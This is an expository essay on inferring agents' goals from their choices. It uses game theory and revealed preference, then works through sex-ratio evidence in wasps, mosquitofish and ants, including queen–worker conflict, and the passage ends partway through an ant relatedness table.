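# Inferring an agent's goals from its strategic choices

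## Reading goals from choices in games: the basic idea

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the subject its first general form in 1944. Economists, political scientists and, since the 1970s, biologists have used it mainly to predict what participants will do, given their goals. An observer who knows the situation and sees the choices can also reason backwards and ask which goals would have led to them. If one candidate goal would have led to those choices and the other candidates would have led to different ones, the observer has evidence about the participant's goal.

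Inferring goals from choices matters most when asking the agent would not reliably reveal them. A wasp cannot report its goals, and a bidder in an auction may have good reason to misreport them. In this research, an agent's goal is whatever its behaviour maximises, or appears to maximise, whether or not the agent has any conscious aim.

### The terms, with one table

In the technical sense, a game is any situation in which each agent's outcome depends on the choices of others as well as its own. The agents are called players. A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does in every situation that could arise in the game. A payoff function represents a player's goal mathematically by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the player does more to reach.

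The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two suspects must each either stay silent (cooperate) or confess and implicate the other (defect), without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below come from Aki Lehtinen's *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (2011). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
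| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player its highest payoff, given what the others do. If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player earns 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defecting is the best response in both cases, and the same is true for the column player, so both defect. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Each player earns 2, though each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated, and neither can earn more by changing only its own strategy.

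Biologists apply the same analysis to creatures that do not reason by treating the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma as fitness, an organism's expected contribution of offspring or gene copies to later generations. They assume that each animal inherits its strategy and meets others at random. In a population of defectors, a rare cooperator meets almost nobody but defectors, so it gets 1 while they get 2, and it leaves fewer descendants. In a population of cooperators, a rare defector gets 4 while they get 3, so defection spreads. Defection, unlike cooperation, is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), meaning that once it is common in a population, no rare alternative can invade.

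Some games have no single strategy with this property. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, described one in an interview with the podcast host Sean Carroll. Among certain lizards, males keep a harem, stay with one mate for the season, or roam and mate with any female they meet. Roamers do best among harem-keepers, monogamous males do best among roamers, and harem-keepers do best among monogamous males, so whichever type becomes common gives another type an advantage. Selection then makes the common type rarer, without any lizard reasoning about strategy.

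Nash equilibrium and the ESS are both solution concepts, rules for deriving a prediction from a game. Neither predicts much about an agent whose choices are unrelated to the payoffs. Inferring goals from choices therefore requires an agent that is approximately strategic, meaning that its choices respond to the payoffs and to others' behaviour roughly as a best response would. An agent can become strategic through deliberation, learning or natural selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, calling an action "chosen" means only that the agent took it when another was available.

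### Choice without an opponent

Economists inferred preferences from behaviour before anyone did so with games. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people buy rather than on the satisfaction they get from it. The method of revealed preference is to infer what an agent prefers from what it chooses when other options are available. If a shopper can afford either a basket of apples or a basket of pears and takes the apples, the choice reveals a preference for the apples. A single choice cannot show whether the shopper's preferences are consistent, because some preference will always fit it. But if the same shopper later takes the pears when the apples are also available, the two choices conflict and violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. Schenone (2023) explains in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* that choices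 obeying the axiom yield a ranking that is complete (it compares any two options) and transitive (if apples beat pears and pears beat plums, apples beat plums). The ranking also rationalises the choices, meaning that the agent always took the highest-ranked option available. This result assumes that the observer has seen choices from a full enough range of menus (sets of available options).

A ranking of the options is enough to describe a shopper's preferences. Players in a game are usually uncertain about what the others will do, so their payoffs must also reflect how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived such payoffs from choices between gambles. Suppose someone likes tea best, then water, then coffee, and is indifferent between a glass of water and a lottery ticket with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of coffee. If coffee has a payoff of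 0 and tea a payoff of 1, water has a payoff of 0.7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so a payoff function is fixed only up to changes of scale.

Samuelson's proposal has led to many theories that differ sharply, and Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, calls revealed preference a broad framework for analysing choice rather than one specific theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists follow Samuelson because they want game theory to cover a bee or a firm as readily as a person. Samuelson himself had doubts about extending the approach this far. In a 1963 remark that Lehtinen quotes, he could not see why "a beast with no mind" should satisfy the weak axiom. Natural selection is a possible reason, but researchers would still need to check whether a given animal satisfies the axiom.

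Even with no opponent, a choice can mislead an observer about a person's goals. Zollman told Carroll about an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which a diner in a sushi restaurant eats the whole lump of wasabi at once. The diner may love wasabi or may have mistaken it for guacamole, and someone watching from the next table cannot tell which without asking.

### Why games are harder

A shopper who picks apples gets apples, but when a player in a game picks a strategy, the outcome also depends on someone else. Lehtinen uses a very small game to show how badly this can mislead an observer.

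Player 1 moves first and picks L or R. After L, player 2 picks between outcomes A and D. After R, player 2 picks between B and C. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are A = (2, 4), B = (3, 2) and C = D = (0, 3), and both players know them. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. After L, player 2 compares 4 from A with 3 from D and takes A. After R, it compares 2 from B with 3 from C and takes C. Player 1 can foresee both replies, so it expects 2 from L and 0 from R. It therefore picks L, and player 2 picks A.

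Player 1 nevertheless prefers B to A. An observer who applied the reasoning from the fruit stall would see that B was one of the game's outcomes and that player 1 ended up with A, and would wrongly infer that player 1 prefers A to B, even though player 1 never had the option to choose B.

Player 2's move shows that it prefers A to D. Player 1's move shows that it prefers A to C, but only if the observer already knows that player 2 would have answered R with C. Without that knowledge, L could mean either that player 2 would have picked C and player 1 prefers A to C, or that player 2 would have picked B and player 1 prefers A to B. Watching the same game again will not show which is true, because player 1 never picks R. Lehtinen makes this a general objection. Observers see equilibrium play, so they cannot learn preferences that would show only off that path.

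Economists would say that the play does not identify player 1's goal, meaning that it does not narrow the possibilities to one payoff function. A different player 1, with payoffs of 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for the rest, would also pick L. Telling the two apart requires a change in player 2's incentives. If player 2's payoff from B rises to 5, player 2 will answer R with B, so Lehtinen's player 1 will switch to R while the other stays with L. Much of the practical work in inferring goals consists of finding such changes in nature or in markets, or creating them in a laboratory.

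Some of an agent's preferences cannot be observed directly in its choices, even if the game is changed. Lehtinen borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, who then accepts or refuses. Darcy's payoffs are 3 if she accepts, 2 if he never asks and 1 if she refuses. Hers, in the same order, are 1, 2 and 3. She would refuse, so he does not propose, and his neighbours see no sign that he wants to marry. Darcy can never choose between acceptance and refusal, because Elizabeth makes that choice. He could reveal his ranking indirectly if he proposed whenever he was confident she would accept and stayed silent whenever he expected her to refuse, but an observer would need to know what he expected.

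Even a long record of choices does not always reveal an agent's goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. The first bridge is safe, the second carries a 10% chance of death from falling rocks, and the third a 20% chance of death from cobras. The fugitive cares only about surviving. If he always took the safe bridge, the pursuer would wait there, so in equilibrium both use mixed strategies, choosing at random with set probabilities. He takes the safe bridge with probability 36/121 (about 30%), the one with rocks with probability 40/121 (33%) and the one with cobras with probability 45/121 (37%), so he uses the most dangerous bridge most often. The pursuer gains less by guarding a bridge that may kill him anyway, so he has to use it more to keep her from concentrating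 on the others. Someone who inferred his preferences from how often he used each bridge would wrongly conclude that he prefers the one with cobras.

### What a failed prediction refutes

In every one of these cases the observer needs more than the choice. A prediction in game theory has the form

goal + options + beliefs + solution concept → predicted choice,

where beliefs are what the players expect about the world and about each other's choices. It is a joint hypothesis. If the predicted choice does not appear, logic shows only that at least one item on the left is wrong, and it does not say which. Lehtinen applies this to laboratory games: when subjects depart from the prediction, either the model had the wrong payoffs, or the solution concept was faulty, or the players were not rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the modeller may have mistaken the strategies available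 to the players or the information they had. Theorists disagree over whether payoffs merely summarise choices or describe preferences that lie behind them, but the observer has the same bundle to sort out on either view.

An experimenter can use choices in a game to measure the payoffs by assuming the solution concept, or to test the solution concept by assuming the payoffs. Lehtinen points out that the same choices cannot do both.

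Suppose two strangers play the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table once, for money. If each cares only about their own money, both should defect. Yet Lehtinen quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore as saying that about half of inexperienced subjects cooperate.

The players may also value each other's money, which changes their payoffs. If each values the partner's money at some fraction w of their own, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 4 + w. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1 + 4w and defecting 2 + 2w. In both cases, cooperating is worth more when w exceeds one half. People who care that much about each other are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if the sums of money match the table, because their payoffs are different. Zollman also made this point to Carroll.

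A wholly selfish player might cooperate too, if it expected to meet the partner again. Suppose it believes that after each round there is a probability p of another, and that the partner will cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for good. Steady cooperation yields 3 a round, while defecting yields 4 once and 2 a round afterwards. Cooperation therefore yields more when 3/(1 − p) is greater than 4 + 2p/(1 − p), which is true when p is greater than one half. Although the experimenter has announced a single round, most people's experience with such dilemmas comes from repeated dealings with people they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes early cooperation in the laboratory to subjects carrying over this experience and at first playing as if the game were one round of many.

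Alternatively, the cooperators may have made a mistake, such as misreading the instructions or not yet seeing that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. In that case, the model's payoffs and beliefs can both be right while its solution concept is wrong.

Subjects who play repeatedly tend to drift towards defection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that experimenters should not infer payoffs from behaviour until it has settled down. The drift helps somewhat in choosing between these accounts. It counts against the idea that subjects have a fixed concern for one another, since such a concern should survive practice. It is much less useful for telling whether subjects are following a habit carried over from repeated dealings or simply making a mistake, because practice would weaken both. It also doesn't rule out conditional concern, where players are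 kind to partners only as long as their partners are kind back.

Because of ambiguities like these, the investigator works in a certain order. The first step is to state the rival goals and derive what each predicts, as biologists have done for the ratio of sons to daughters. Doing this before looking at the choices matters a great deal. Lehtinen quotes Binmore's observation that, in a finite game where the players see every earlier move, backward induction is compatible with any behaviour if the theorist may fill in the payoffs afterwards. Second, the investigator identifies the agent, since a firm's bid may serve the firm or the manager who drew it up. Third, the investigator checks that the agent is approximately strategic, because a payoff function fitted to choices that ignore the payoffs describes nobody's goal. Only then is it worth testing whether any goal would fit the choices, or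 estimating the one that fits best. Last, the investigator tries to rule out that the same choices came from a different belief or from a constraint, meaning a limit on what the agent can do, know or compute. The earlier checks could all miss such an explanation, as they could for the diner with the wasabi.

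## Deriving what each candidate goal predicts: the sex-ratio case

West, Dall and colleagues point out in *Behavioural Ecology in the 21st Century* that economists have to guess what people are trying to maximise, whereas the theory of natural selection gives biologists a leading candidate, fitness. Fitness still needs to be compared with other possible goals, such as maximising the growth of the animal's whole group or the animal's lead over its neighbours. The proportion of sons in a mother's brood is useful for this comparison because each goal predicts a specific value.

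### Fisher's argument

Most species produce about as many sons as daughters. The British geneticist Ronald Fisher explained why in 1930, and Massenkoff, Hoffman and Yoeli illustrate his argument with numbers in *Sex Ratios and the Power of Game Theory*. Suppose a generation of 50 males and 100 females has 200 offspring. Each has one father and one mother, so the males average four offspring and the females two. A mother can therefore expect twice as many grandchildren from a son as from a daughter. Mothers with an inherited tendency to have sons leave more grandchildren than average, so the tendency spreads and males become more common. The advantage shrinks as the numbers even out and disappears when they are equal. When females are scarcer, the same process favours daughters. Equal numbers are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

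Strictly, Fisher's result is that parents should put the same total effort into each sex, so if a daughter takes twice as much effort to raise as a son, there should be twice as many sons. Ant species whose females are much heavier than their males do raise relatively few females. The result doesn't depend on how evenly males share the matings. One male elephant seal may hold a harem of up to a hundred females while many others father no young, but if there are as many males as females, the average son still has as many young as the average daughter.

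A population would grow faster with fewer males, because one male and three females can have more young than two of each. If sex ratios maximised population growth, species in which one male can mate with many females should produce few males. In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (1967), Hamilton looked for this in bark beetles. In one group, the male flies to a new tree, cuts a chamber and attracts up to eight females, while many males die without attracting any. Yet half the young are male, with one possible exception among the species he reviewed.

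On its own, a ratio of one half is weak evidence about goals. In many animals, the sex chromosomes assign sex much as a coin toss would, which would give equal numbers of males and females even if selection had never favoured them. Kahn, Kokko and Jennions (2013), in *Adaptive sex allocation in anticipation of changes in offspring mating opportunities*, note that the most powerful tests come from cases where the theory predicts a different ratio.

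### Hamilton's model

Fisher assumed that a son competes for mates with males from the whole population. Hamilton worked out what happens when a son competes only with the males he grew up beside. The parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* roughly fits Hamilton's case. A female lays her eggs on a fly pupa, which other females may use too. Her sons cannot fly, according to *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis*, so they stay and compete for the females that emerge there. Those females typically mate once and then leave to find new hosts.

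In the model, n mothers lay equal broods on one patch, the offspring mate at random among themselves, and the mated daughters leave. Suppose one mother produces a fraction r of sons and each of the others produces r*. If each brood counts as one unit, her fitness is

W = (1 − r) + r × [(1 − r) + (n − 1)(1 − r*)] / [r + (n − 1)r*].

The first term is the number of her daughters. The second is the number of her sons times the number of females per male on the patch, which is how many mates each son can expect.

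At the stable value of r*, a mother who starts with the same ratio as everyone else gains nothing by changing it slightly. Let m be the number of females per male when all the mothers use r*. If one mother replaces a daughter with a son, her fitness changes by

−1 + m − 1/n − m/n.

She loses a daughter, hence the −1, and gains a son who finds m mates. There is also one female fewer on the patch, and her own sons would have mated with that female with probability 1/n. Finally, the new son takes m matings from other males, and a share 1/n of that loss falls on his brothers. Setting the sum to zero gives m = (n + 1)/(n − 1). Since the fraction of sons is 1/(1 + m),

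r* = (n − 1)/(2n).

When there are very many mothers, the terms in 1/n vanish, m becomes 1, and the result is Fisher's one half. With a single mother, the sum is −2 for any value of m, so she gains by having fewer sons until she has just enough to fertilise all her daughters.

The rival goals predict different sex ratios in the same game. If the mothers maximised the number of mated females leaving the whole patch, they would produce only enough sons to mate with all the daughters, however many mothers there were. If each mother maximised her lead over the others, she would gain by producing more of whichever sex was scarcer on the patch, until the sexes were equal. Hamilton derived this ratio of one half for two mothers, and the reasoning holds for any larger number. Fisher also predicted one half, but for mothers maximising their descendants in a different game, where mating is population-wide.

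| Mothers on the patch (n) | Own descendants, (n − 1)/(2n) | Own descendants, corrected for inbreeding in wasps | Output of the whole patch | Fisher's one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (as few sons as will do) | 0 (as few sons as will do) | as few sons as will do | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 | as few sons as will do | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.38 | as few sons as will do | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | as few sons as will do | 0.50 |

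Hamilton's payoffs for two mothers show why selection favours the ratio in the second column. If both produce hardly any sons, each has a fitness of 2. If one switches to a quarter sons, her fitness rises to 2.5 and the other's falls to 1. If both produce a quarter, each gets 1.5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which producing a quarter sons is defection. A mother who produces half sons does better than a neighbour who produces a quarter, by 1.33 to 1.17, but she would get 1.5 if she also produced a quarter.

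The third column of the table corrects for an effect of inbreeding in wasps. A wasp's fertilised eggs become daughters and her unfertilised eggs become sons, so a mother can control the sex of each egg. Because sons have no father, inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, which favours daughters. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, correct for this by multiplying Hamilton's ratio by (1 + F)/(1 + 2F), where F is the inbreeding coefficient, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If every patch has n mothers, the multiplier equals (4n − 2)/(4n − 1). For two mothers, F is 0.2 and the stable ratio falls from 1/4 to 3/14, or about 0.214. In 1967 Hamilton had simulated the genetics of this case on a computer and found a stable ratio between 0.205 and 0.215, but he could not explain why it was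 below a quarter.

A wasp is unlikely to know how inbred her population currently is, so her behaviour should reflect its usual level of inbreeding. This gives a second prediction, about differences between species. With two mothers on a patch, a species with no inbreeding should produce 25% sons, and one with F = 0.6 should produce about 18%.

### Tests on wasps

Hamilton already had some data on *Nasonia* from H. G. Wylie, who reported in 1966 that females produced 59% sons on a host that already held another female's eggs and had other females walking over it, compared with 20% for control females. Male larvae survive overcrowding better than female larvae, which could have caused the same rise, so Wylie manipulated the eggs to prevent overcrowding. The 59% figure is higher than any ratio in the table. Hamilton claimed only that the effect was in the predicted direction, and noted that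 the laboratory stock was not fresh from the wild.

A more demanding test compares second arrivals whose broods differ in size. Suppose the first female's brood is 10% male. Leaving inbreeding aside, the method used above gives the second female's best ratio as 22% sons if her brood is as large as the first, 35% if it is half as large, 72% if it is a fifth as large, and 100% if it is a tenth as large. When her brood is relatively small, her sons find many mates among the other female's daughters, and few of their competitors are brothers. *Parasitoid Sex Ratios* recounts that John Werren expanded and tested the theory in 1980 and 1983. In *Nasonia*, he found that the smaller the second brood was relative to the first, the larger its share of sons, as predicted. Such experiments need females with plenty of sperm, because a shortage also leads to male-biased broods, as *Sperm Limitation Produces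 Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp, Nasonia vitripennis* (Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues, 2022) reports.

Fig wasps make it easier to vary the number of mothers. One or a few females enter a fig, lay their eggs and, in many species, die inside. Their sons mate within the fig and chew an exit hole for the females. Researchers can count the dead mothers in wild figs, or bag the figs to keep other wasps out and introduce a chosen number of females. Edward Allen Herre compared 13 species in 1987. According to Massenkoff and colleagues, he found that more inbred species had a stronger bias towards daughters, and that in some species females produced more sons when they shared a fig.

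Greeff and Kjellberg have since compiled 36 data sets on 25 species. The share of sons almost always rises with the number of mothers. It fell in only 2 of the 33 data sets that included figs with two mothers, and in only 1 of the 25 that included figs with three. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical shares of about 10% with one mother, 25% with two and 40% with four, levelling off around 50%. These figures are slightly above the corrected formula, while Greeff and Kjellberg's averages are below it, by 1.5 percentage points for two mothers and 4.3 for three. The rival goals fit the data less well. If the wasps were maximising the whole fig's output, the share of sons would stay near its single-mother level, and Fisher's one half is far too high for figs with few mothers.

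Some or all of the rise could still come from a simpler process. Fig wasps lay mostly sons first and mostly daughters afterwards. Females sharing a fig often lay fewer eggs each, so each brood stops earlier and contains a larger share of sons, even if no female responds to the others. In seven of the species that Greeff and Kjellberg examined, the number of sons per mother hardly changed between one mother and two while the number of daughters fell, as this explanation implies. But data on a partly overlapping set of 13 species show each mother producing more sons when other females are present, which the order of laying cannot explain. In two species, researchers added females that they had made unable to reproduce, by irradiation or by cutting off the egg-laying organ, and the fertile females still produced more sons.

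Some predictions also fail outright. The theory predicts that a female who has mated with her brother will produce a larger share of daughters, but Shuker, Reece and colleagues (2004), in *Sib-mating does not lead to facultative sex ratio adjustment*, found no such adjustment in *Nasonia*. *Melittobia* wasps hardly adjust their sex ratio to the number of mothers. Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023), in *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*, discuss *Sclerodermus* wasps, whose broods stay overwhelmingly female even in large groups. Greeff and Kjellberg also repeat Steven Orzack's objection that most fig wasp studies report averages. An average can equal the predicted ratio even if hardly any individual mother produces it.

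We would expect natural selection to leave some of this imprecision, because small errors barely reduce fitness. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that if all other mothers produced 50% sons, a mother alone in a fig would increase her fitness by 80% by producing only 10% sons. But when two mothers share a fig and the best choice is 45 sons among 210 eggs, anything from 42 to 48 sons gives at least 99.9% of the maximum fitness. As these figures would lead us to expect, the wasps show the large bias toward daughters more reliably than the fine adjustment.

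### A test on fish

Kahn and colleagues tested a different consequence of the same goal in mosquitofish, small freshwater fish with no local mating of the kind Hamilton described. They studied three populations in Canberra, Australia, which breed in spring and autumn. Fish born in spring breed once, that autumn. Fish born in autumn survive the winter and breed in spring. The males then die, but some females live to breed again in autumn.

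A son born in spring will therefore find females of two generations to mate with, which should favour sons in spring. A daughter born in autumn may breed twice but her brother only once, which should favour daughters in autumn. The expected strength of these biases depends on k, the number of eggs that old females produce in autumn for each egg from young ones. The stable share of sons, found by equating the genetic contributions of sons and daughters, is (1 + k)/(2 + k) in spring and (2 + k)/(4 + 4k) in autumn. If no females survive to breed twice, k is zero and both formulas give one half.

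The researchers estimated k by netting fish every two weeks and measuring how fecundity increased with body length. They then collected 30 pregnant females per population in each season, 180 in all, and determined the sex of 4,279 offspring.

| Population | k | Predicted share of sons, spring | Predicted share of sons, autumn | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.46 | no significant bias in either season |
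| B | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.38 | more sons in spring, more daughters in autumn |
| C | 1.67 | 0.73 | 0.34 | as in B, with stronger biases |

The six observed ratios fell in exactly the predicted order, which would happen by chance one time in 720. The biases were weaker than predicted, especially in spring. Kahn and colleagues suggest several reasons. They measured k in only one year, and it may usually be lower. Females can store sperm, so some males may father young after they die, which would reduce the difference between the sexes. The fish's sex chromosomes would normally give equal numbers of males and females, and nobody knows how the fish bias their broods.

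### Why a change is better evidence than a match

Suppose someone had studied only figs with two mothers and found 21% sons. This would match the corrected formula almost perfectly, but it would also match a species that produces 21% sons in every fig for reasons unrelated to competition between brothers. Almost any theory with an adjustable constant can be made to fit a single observed value.

Observing a predicted change rules out explanations that apply equally under all conditions. If sons die more often than daughters before anyone counts them, for example, every observed share of sons will be too low, but the share will still rise with the number of mothers. The mosquitofish results are even harder to explain this way, because the bias reverses between seasons and grows with k. A general tendency to produce sons could explain the spring broods but would make the autumn ones more puzzling.

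But changing one condition may change others. More mothers in a fig also means more crowding, which can raise the share of sons simply because of the order in which mothers lay sons and daughters. The experiments with sterile companions address this problem by adding company without adding a second brood.

### One hypothesis, two predictions

An investigator can identify an agent's goal correctly and still test the wrong prediction. In 1973 Robert Trivers and Dan Willard proposed that, where reproductive success varies more among males than among females, mothers in good condition should prefer sons and mothers in poor condition should prefer daughters. They reasoned that a mother's condition affects her offspring's, and that good condition helps a male more than a female. Veller, Haig and Nowak explain in *The Trivers–Willard hypothesis* (2016) that researchers have taken "prefer" in two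 ways. Mothers in good condition might have more sons, or they might give each son more care than each daughter.

One of the two predictions can hold without the other, even in a simple case. Let c be an offspring's condition as an adult, and suppose that a son's fitness is 2c and a daughter's is c + 3. The two are equal at c = 3. A mother in poor condition, whose young would reach only c = 2, does better with a daughter (fitness 5) than with a son (fitness 4). A mother whose young would reach c = 5 does better with a son (fitness 10) than with a daughter (fitness 8). The prediction about the sex ratio therefore holds.

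A mother in poor condition who already has a son and a daughter should give any small amount of extra care to her son, because raising an offspring's condition by one unit adds 2 to a son's fitness and only 1 to a daughter's. The same is true of every other mother, so the prediction about care fails. Mothers should divide care according to which offspring gains more from a little extra, even though the choice of which sex to have depends on which is worth more in total. The prediction about care holds only if male fitness rises more slowly than female fitness when condition is poor and faster when it is good. If male fitness instead rises steeply at first and then levels off, mothers in poor condition should give more care to sons and mothers in good condition should give more to daughters.

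The evidence broadly fits this. Veller and colleagues cite a survey of 37 studies of hoofed mammals, in which 29 found a sex-ratio effect in the predicted direction. Of the 15 with statistically significant results, 13 were in that direction. Studies of parental care are fewer and harder to compare. In another survey, only four of eight such studies of non-human mammals found the predicted effect. With these payoffs, the goal of maximising fitness predicts that a mother in poor condition will favour her son, though an observer might count that behaviour as evidence against the goal. Checking the payoffs is difficult because "condition" is an abstraction and researchers have to use a substitute such as body weight.

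### Choosing a game that separates the goals

The successes and failures of this work suggest some rules for choosing where to test rival goals.

1. Choose conditions where the rival goals' predictions are far apart. A mother alone on a patch should produce as few sons as will do, whether she maximises her own descendants or the patch's output. With ten mothers, maximising descendants predicts 45% sons and outscoring the neighbours predicts 50%, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. Two mothers make a much better test, because a quarter lies well away from both rival predictions.

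2. Vary something that changes one goal's prediction and leaves the others where they were. The number of mothers does this on a patch, and the survival of old females does it in mosquitofish.

3. Specify the exact choice that the goal should affect, and derive the prediction for that choice. A prediction about how many sons to have does not carry over to how well to feed them.

4. Use conditions that the agent can detect and that it, or its ancestors, met often. *Nasonia* females detect rivals by their eggs rather than by their presence, West and colleagues report, so they can miscount them. Fig wasps are less accurate with numbers of mothers that their species rarely encounters. Poor performance in an unfamiliar situation is weak evidence that the agent has some other goal.

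5. Prefer conditions where a wrong choice is costly. If 42 sons do almost as well as 45, the difference between them reveals little about what the mother's behaviour maximises.

6. Measure the choice as directly as possible. The theory predicts the sex of the eggs a wasp lays, but most researchers count the adults that emerge. In some fig wasps a third to a half of the young die before then, and in at least one species the males die more often than the females.

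## Finding out whose goal the behaviour serves

A *Nasonia* mother controls the sex of her eggs and has descendants through them, so there was little doubt whose goal her sex ratio might serve. In an ant nest, the queen lays the eggs and her daughters, the workers, rear them. Either could influence how many young queens and males leave the nest, and natural selection favours a different ratio for the queen than for the workers. An observer who is mistaken about whose goal the ratio serves will therefore test the wrong prediction.

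### Why queens and workers disagree

Male ants, like male wasps, develop from unfertilised eggs. A male has only one set of chromosomes, so all his sperm are genetically identical. Two sisters with the same father therefore share every gene they got from him, and on average half of those they got from their mother. Their relatedness, the probability that a gene in one is also in the other through recent common descent, is

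½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

A worker's brother has no father. Half of her genes came from their mother, and each of these has an even chance of being in her brother too, so her relatedness to him is ½ × ½ = ¼. The queen's relatedness to both her sons and her daughters is ½.

Trivers and Hare (1976), in *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects*, combined these figures with Fisher's argument that the scarcer sex has more offspring per head. They assumed that queens and workers both behave in ways that maximise their inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Suppose the population invests F units of food in young queens for every unit it invests in males. A unit invested in males then yields F times as much reproduction as a unit invested in females, because each unit's worth of males has F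 units' worth of females to mate with.

- A worker gains ¾ from a unit invested in sisters and ¼ × F from a unit invested in brothers. The two are equal when F = 3.
- A queen gains ½ from a unit invested in daughters and ½ × F from a unit invested in sons. The two are equal when F = 1.

Workers therefore favour a 3:1 investment in females, while the queen favours 1:1. At any ratio in between, workers gain by shifting investment towards females and the queen gains by shifting it towards males. At 2:1, for example, a worker gains 0.75 from investment in sisters and 0.5 from investment in brothers, while the queen gains 0.5 from investment in daughters and 1 from investment in sons.

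These predictions assume that the nest has one queen who mated with one male, that the young mate across the whole population, and that workers lay no eggs. Trivers and Hare reasoned that, under those conditions, the investment ratio measures the relative power of the queen and the workers. They expected the workers to prevail because they usually outnumber the queen by hundreds to one and feed the brood from egg to adult.

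### What ant colonies produce

Trivers and Hare collected counts of young queens and males from excavated nests of 21 ant species with one queen per nest. Because young queens are usually heavier than males, Trivers and Hare multiplied each count by that sex's dry weight to estimate investment. All 21 species invested more in females. The geometric mean of the female-to-male investment ratios was 3.45:1, with a range of 1.57 to 8.88. Of the six species with the best data, five had ratios between 2.99 and 4.14. The sixth, a leafcutter ant, had a ratio of 1.59. Its workers lay some of the male eggs, which makes males more valuable to the workers and lowers the predicted ratio to 1.94.

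Dry weight probably overstates the energy needed to raise a female. In one species whose energy use another researcher had measured, a female needed about three-quarters of the energy her weight suggested. If the same correction applied to all 21 species, the average ratio would fall to about 2.6, still much closer to the workers' ratio than to the queen's.

The comparison groups are at least as informative as the average. In each of them, the theory predicts that the female bias should disappear.

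| Group | Who rears the young | Predicted ratio, females to males | Average found by Trivers and Hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants with one queen (21 species) | their sisters | 3 | 3.45 |
| Slave-making ants (2 species) | unrelated slaves | 1 | 1.00 |
| Termites (9 species) | siblings equally related to both sexes | 1 | 1.62 |
| Solitary bees and wasps (natural nests) | their mother | 1 | 1.07 |

Slave-making ants raid the nests of other species and carry off larvae and pupae, which grow up to work in the raiders' nest. The slaves are unrelated to the brood they feed, so they gain nothing from either ratio, and the slave-making queen faces no opposition. One of the two species, *Leptothorax duloticus*, mostly enslaves *Leptothorax curvispinosus*, whose workers produce a ratio of about 3:1 in their own nests. The data on solitary bees and wasps are less clear than the table suggests. When Trivers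 and Hare used nests from artificial borings and estimated investment from adult weight, the average ratios rose to about 2. They considered the termite data too limited to be evidence either way.

Alexander and Sherman (1977), in *Local Mate Competition and Parental Investment in Social Insects*, objected that these calculations could be wrong if, for example, queens mate more than once or relatives compete for mates. If brothers compete with each other for mates, a queen also does better by producing more daughters. In Hamilton's model, when two mothers share a patch, a quarter of the offspring are sons, which is a 3:1 ratio of daughters to sons without any influence from workers. An average near 3:1 could therefore fit either the workers' goal or the queen's, depending on the mating system.

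Some of the original data count against this alternative. The fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, the best-studied species in the sample, had a ratio of 3.54, and Trivers and Hare were confident that it seldom inbreeds. Competition between brothers also would not explain why the bias vanishes in slave-makers, unless their mating habits differ too. But the sample included only two slave-making species, and they are closely related, so they provide little independent evidence. A better test would hold the species and its mating system constant and change only the workers' relatedness.

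### Changing the workers' goal and leaving the queen's alone

Queens of the ant *Formica truncorum* provide such a test because some mate with one male and others with several. If a queen uses the sperm of two males equally, any two of her daughters have an even chance of sharing a father, so their average relatedness falls from ¾ to ¼ + ½ × ½ = ½. Their relatedness to their brothers stays at ¼, and the queen's relatedness to her own young does not change.

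In 1990 and 1991, Jacobus Boomsma and Alan Grafen worked out what should happen if workers are in control. Suppose the population as a whole invests 2.5 units in females for every unit in males.

| | Gain from a unit invested in females | Gain from a unit invested in males | Does better by rearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers whose mother mated once | 0.75 | 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625 | females |
| Workers whose mother mated with two males | 0.50 | 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625 | males |
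| The queen, in either colony | 0.50 | 0.50 × 2.5 = 1.25 | males |

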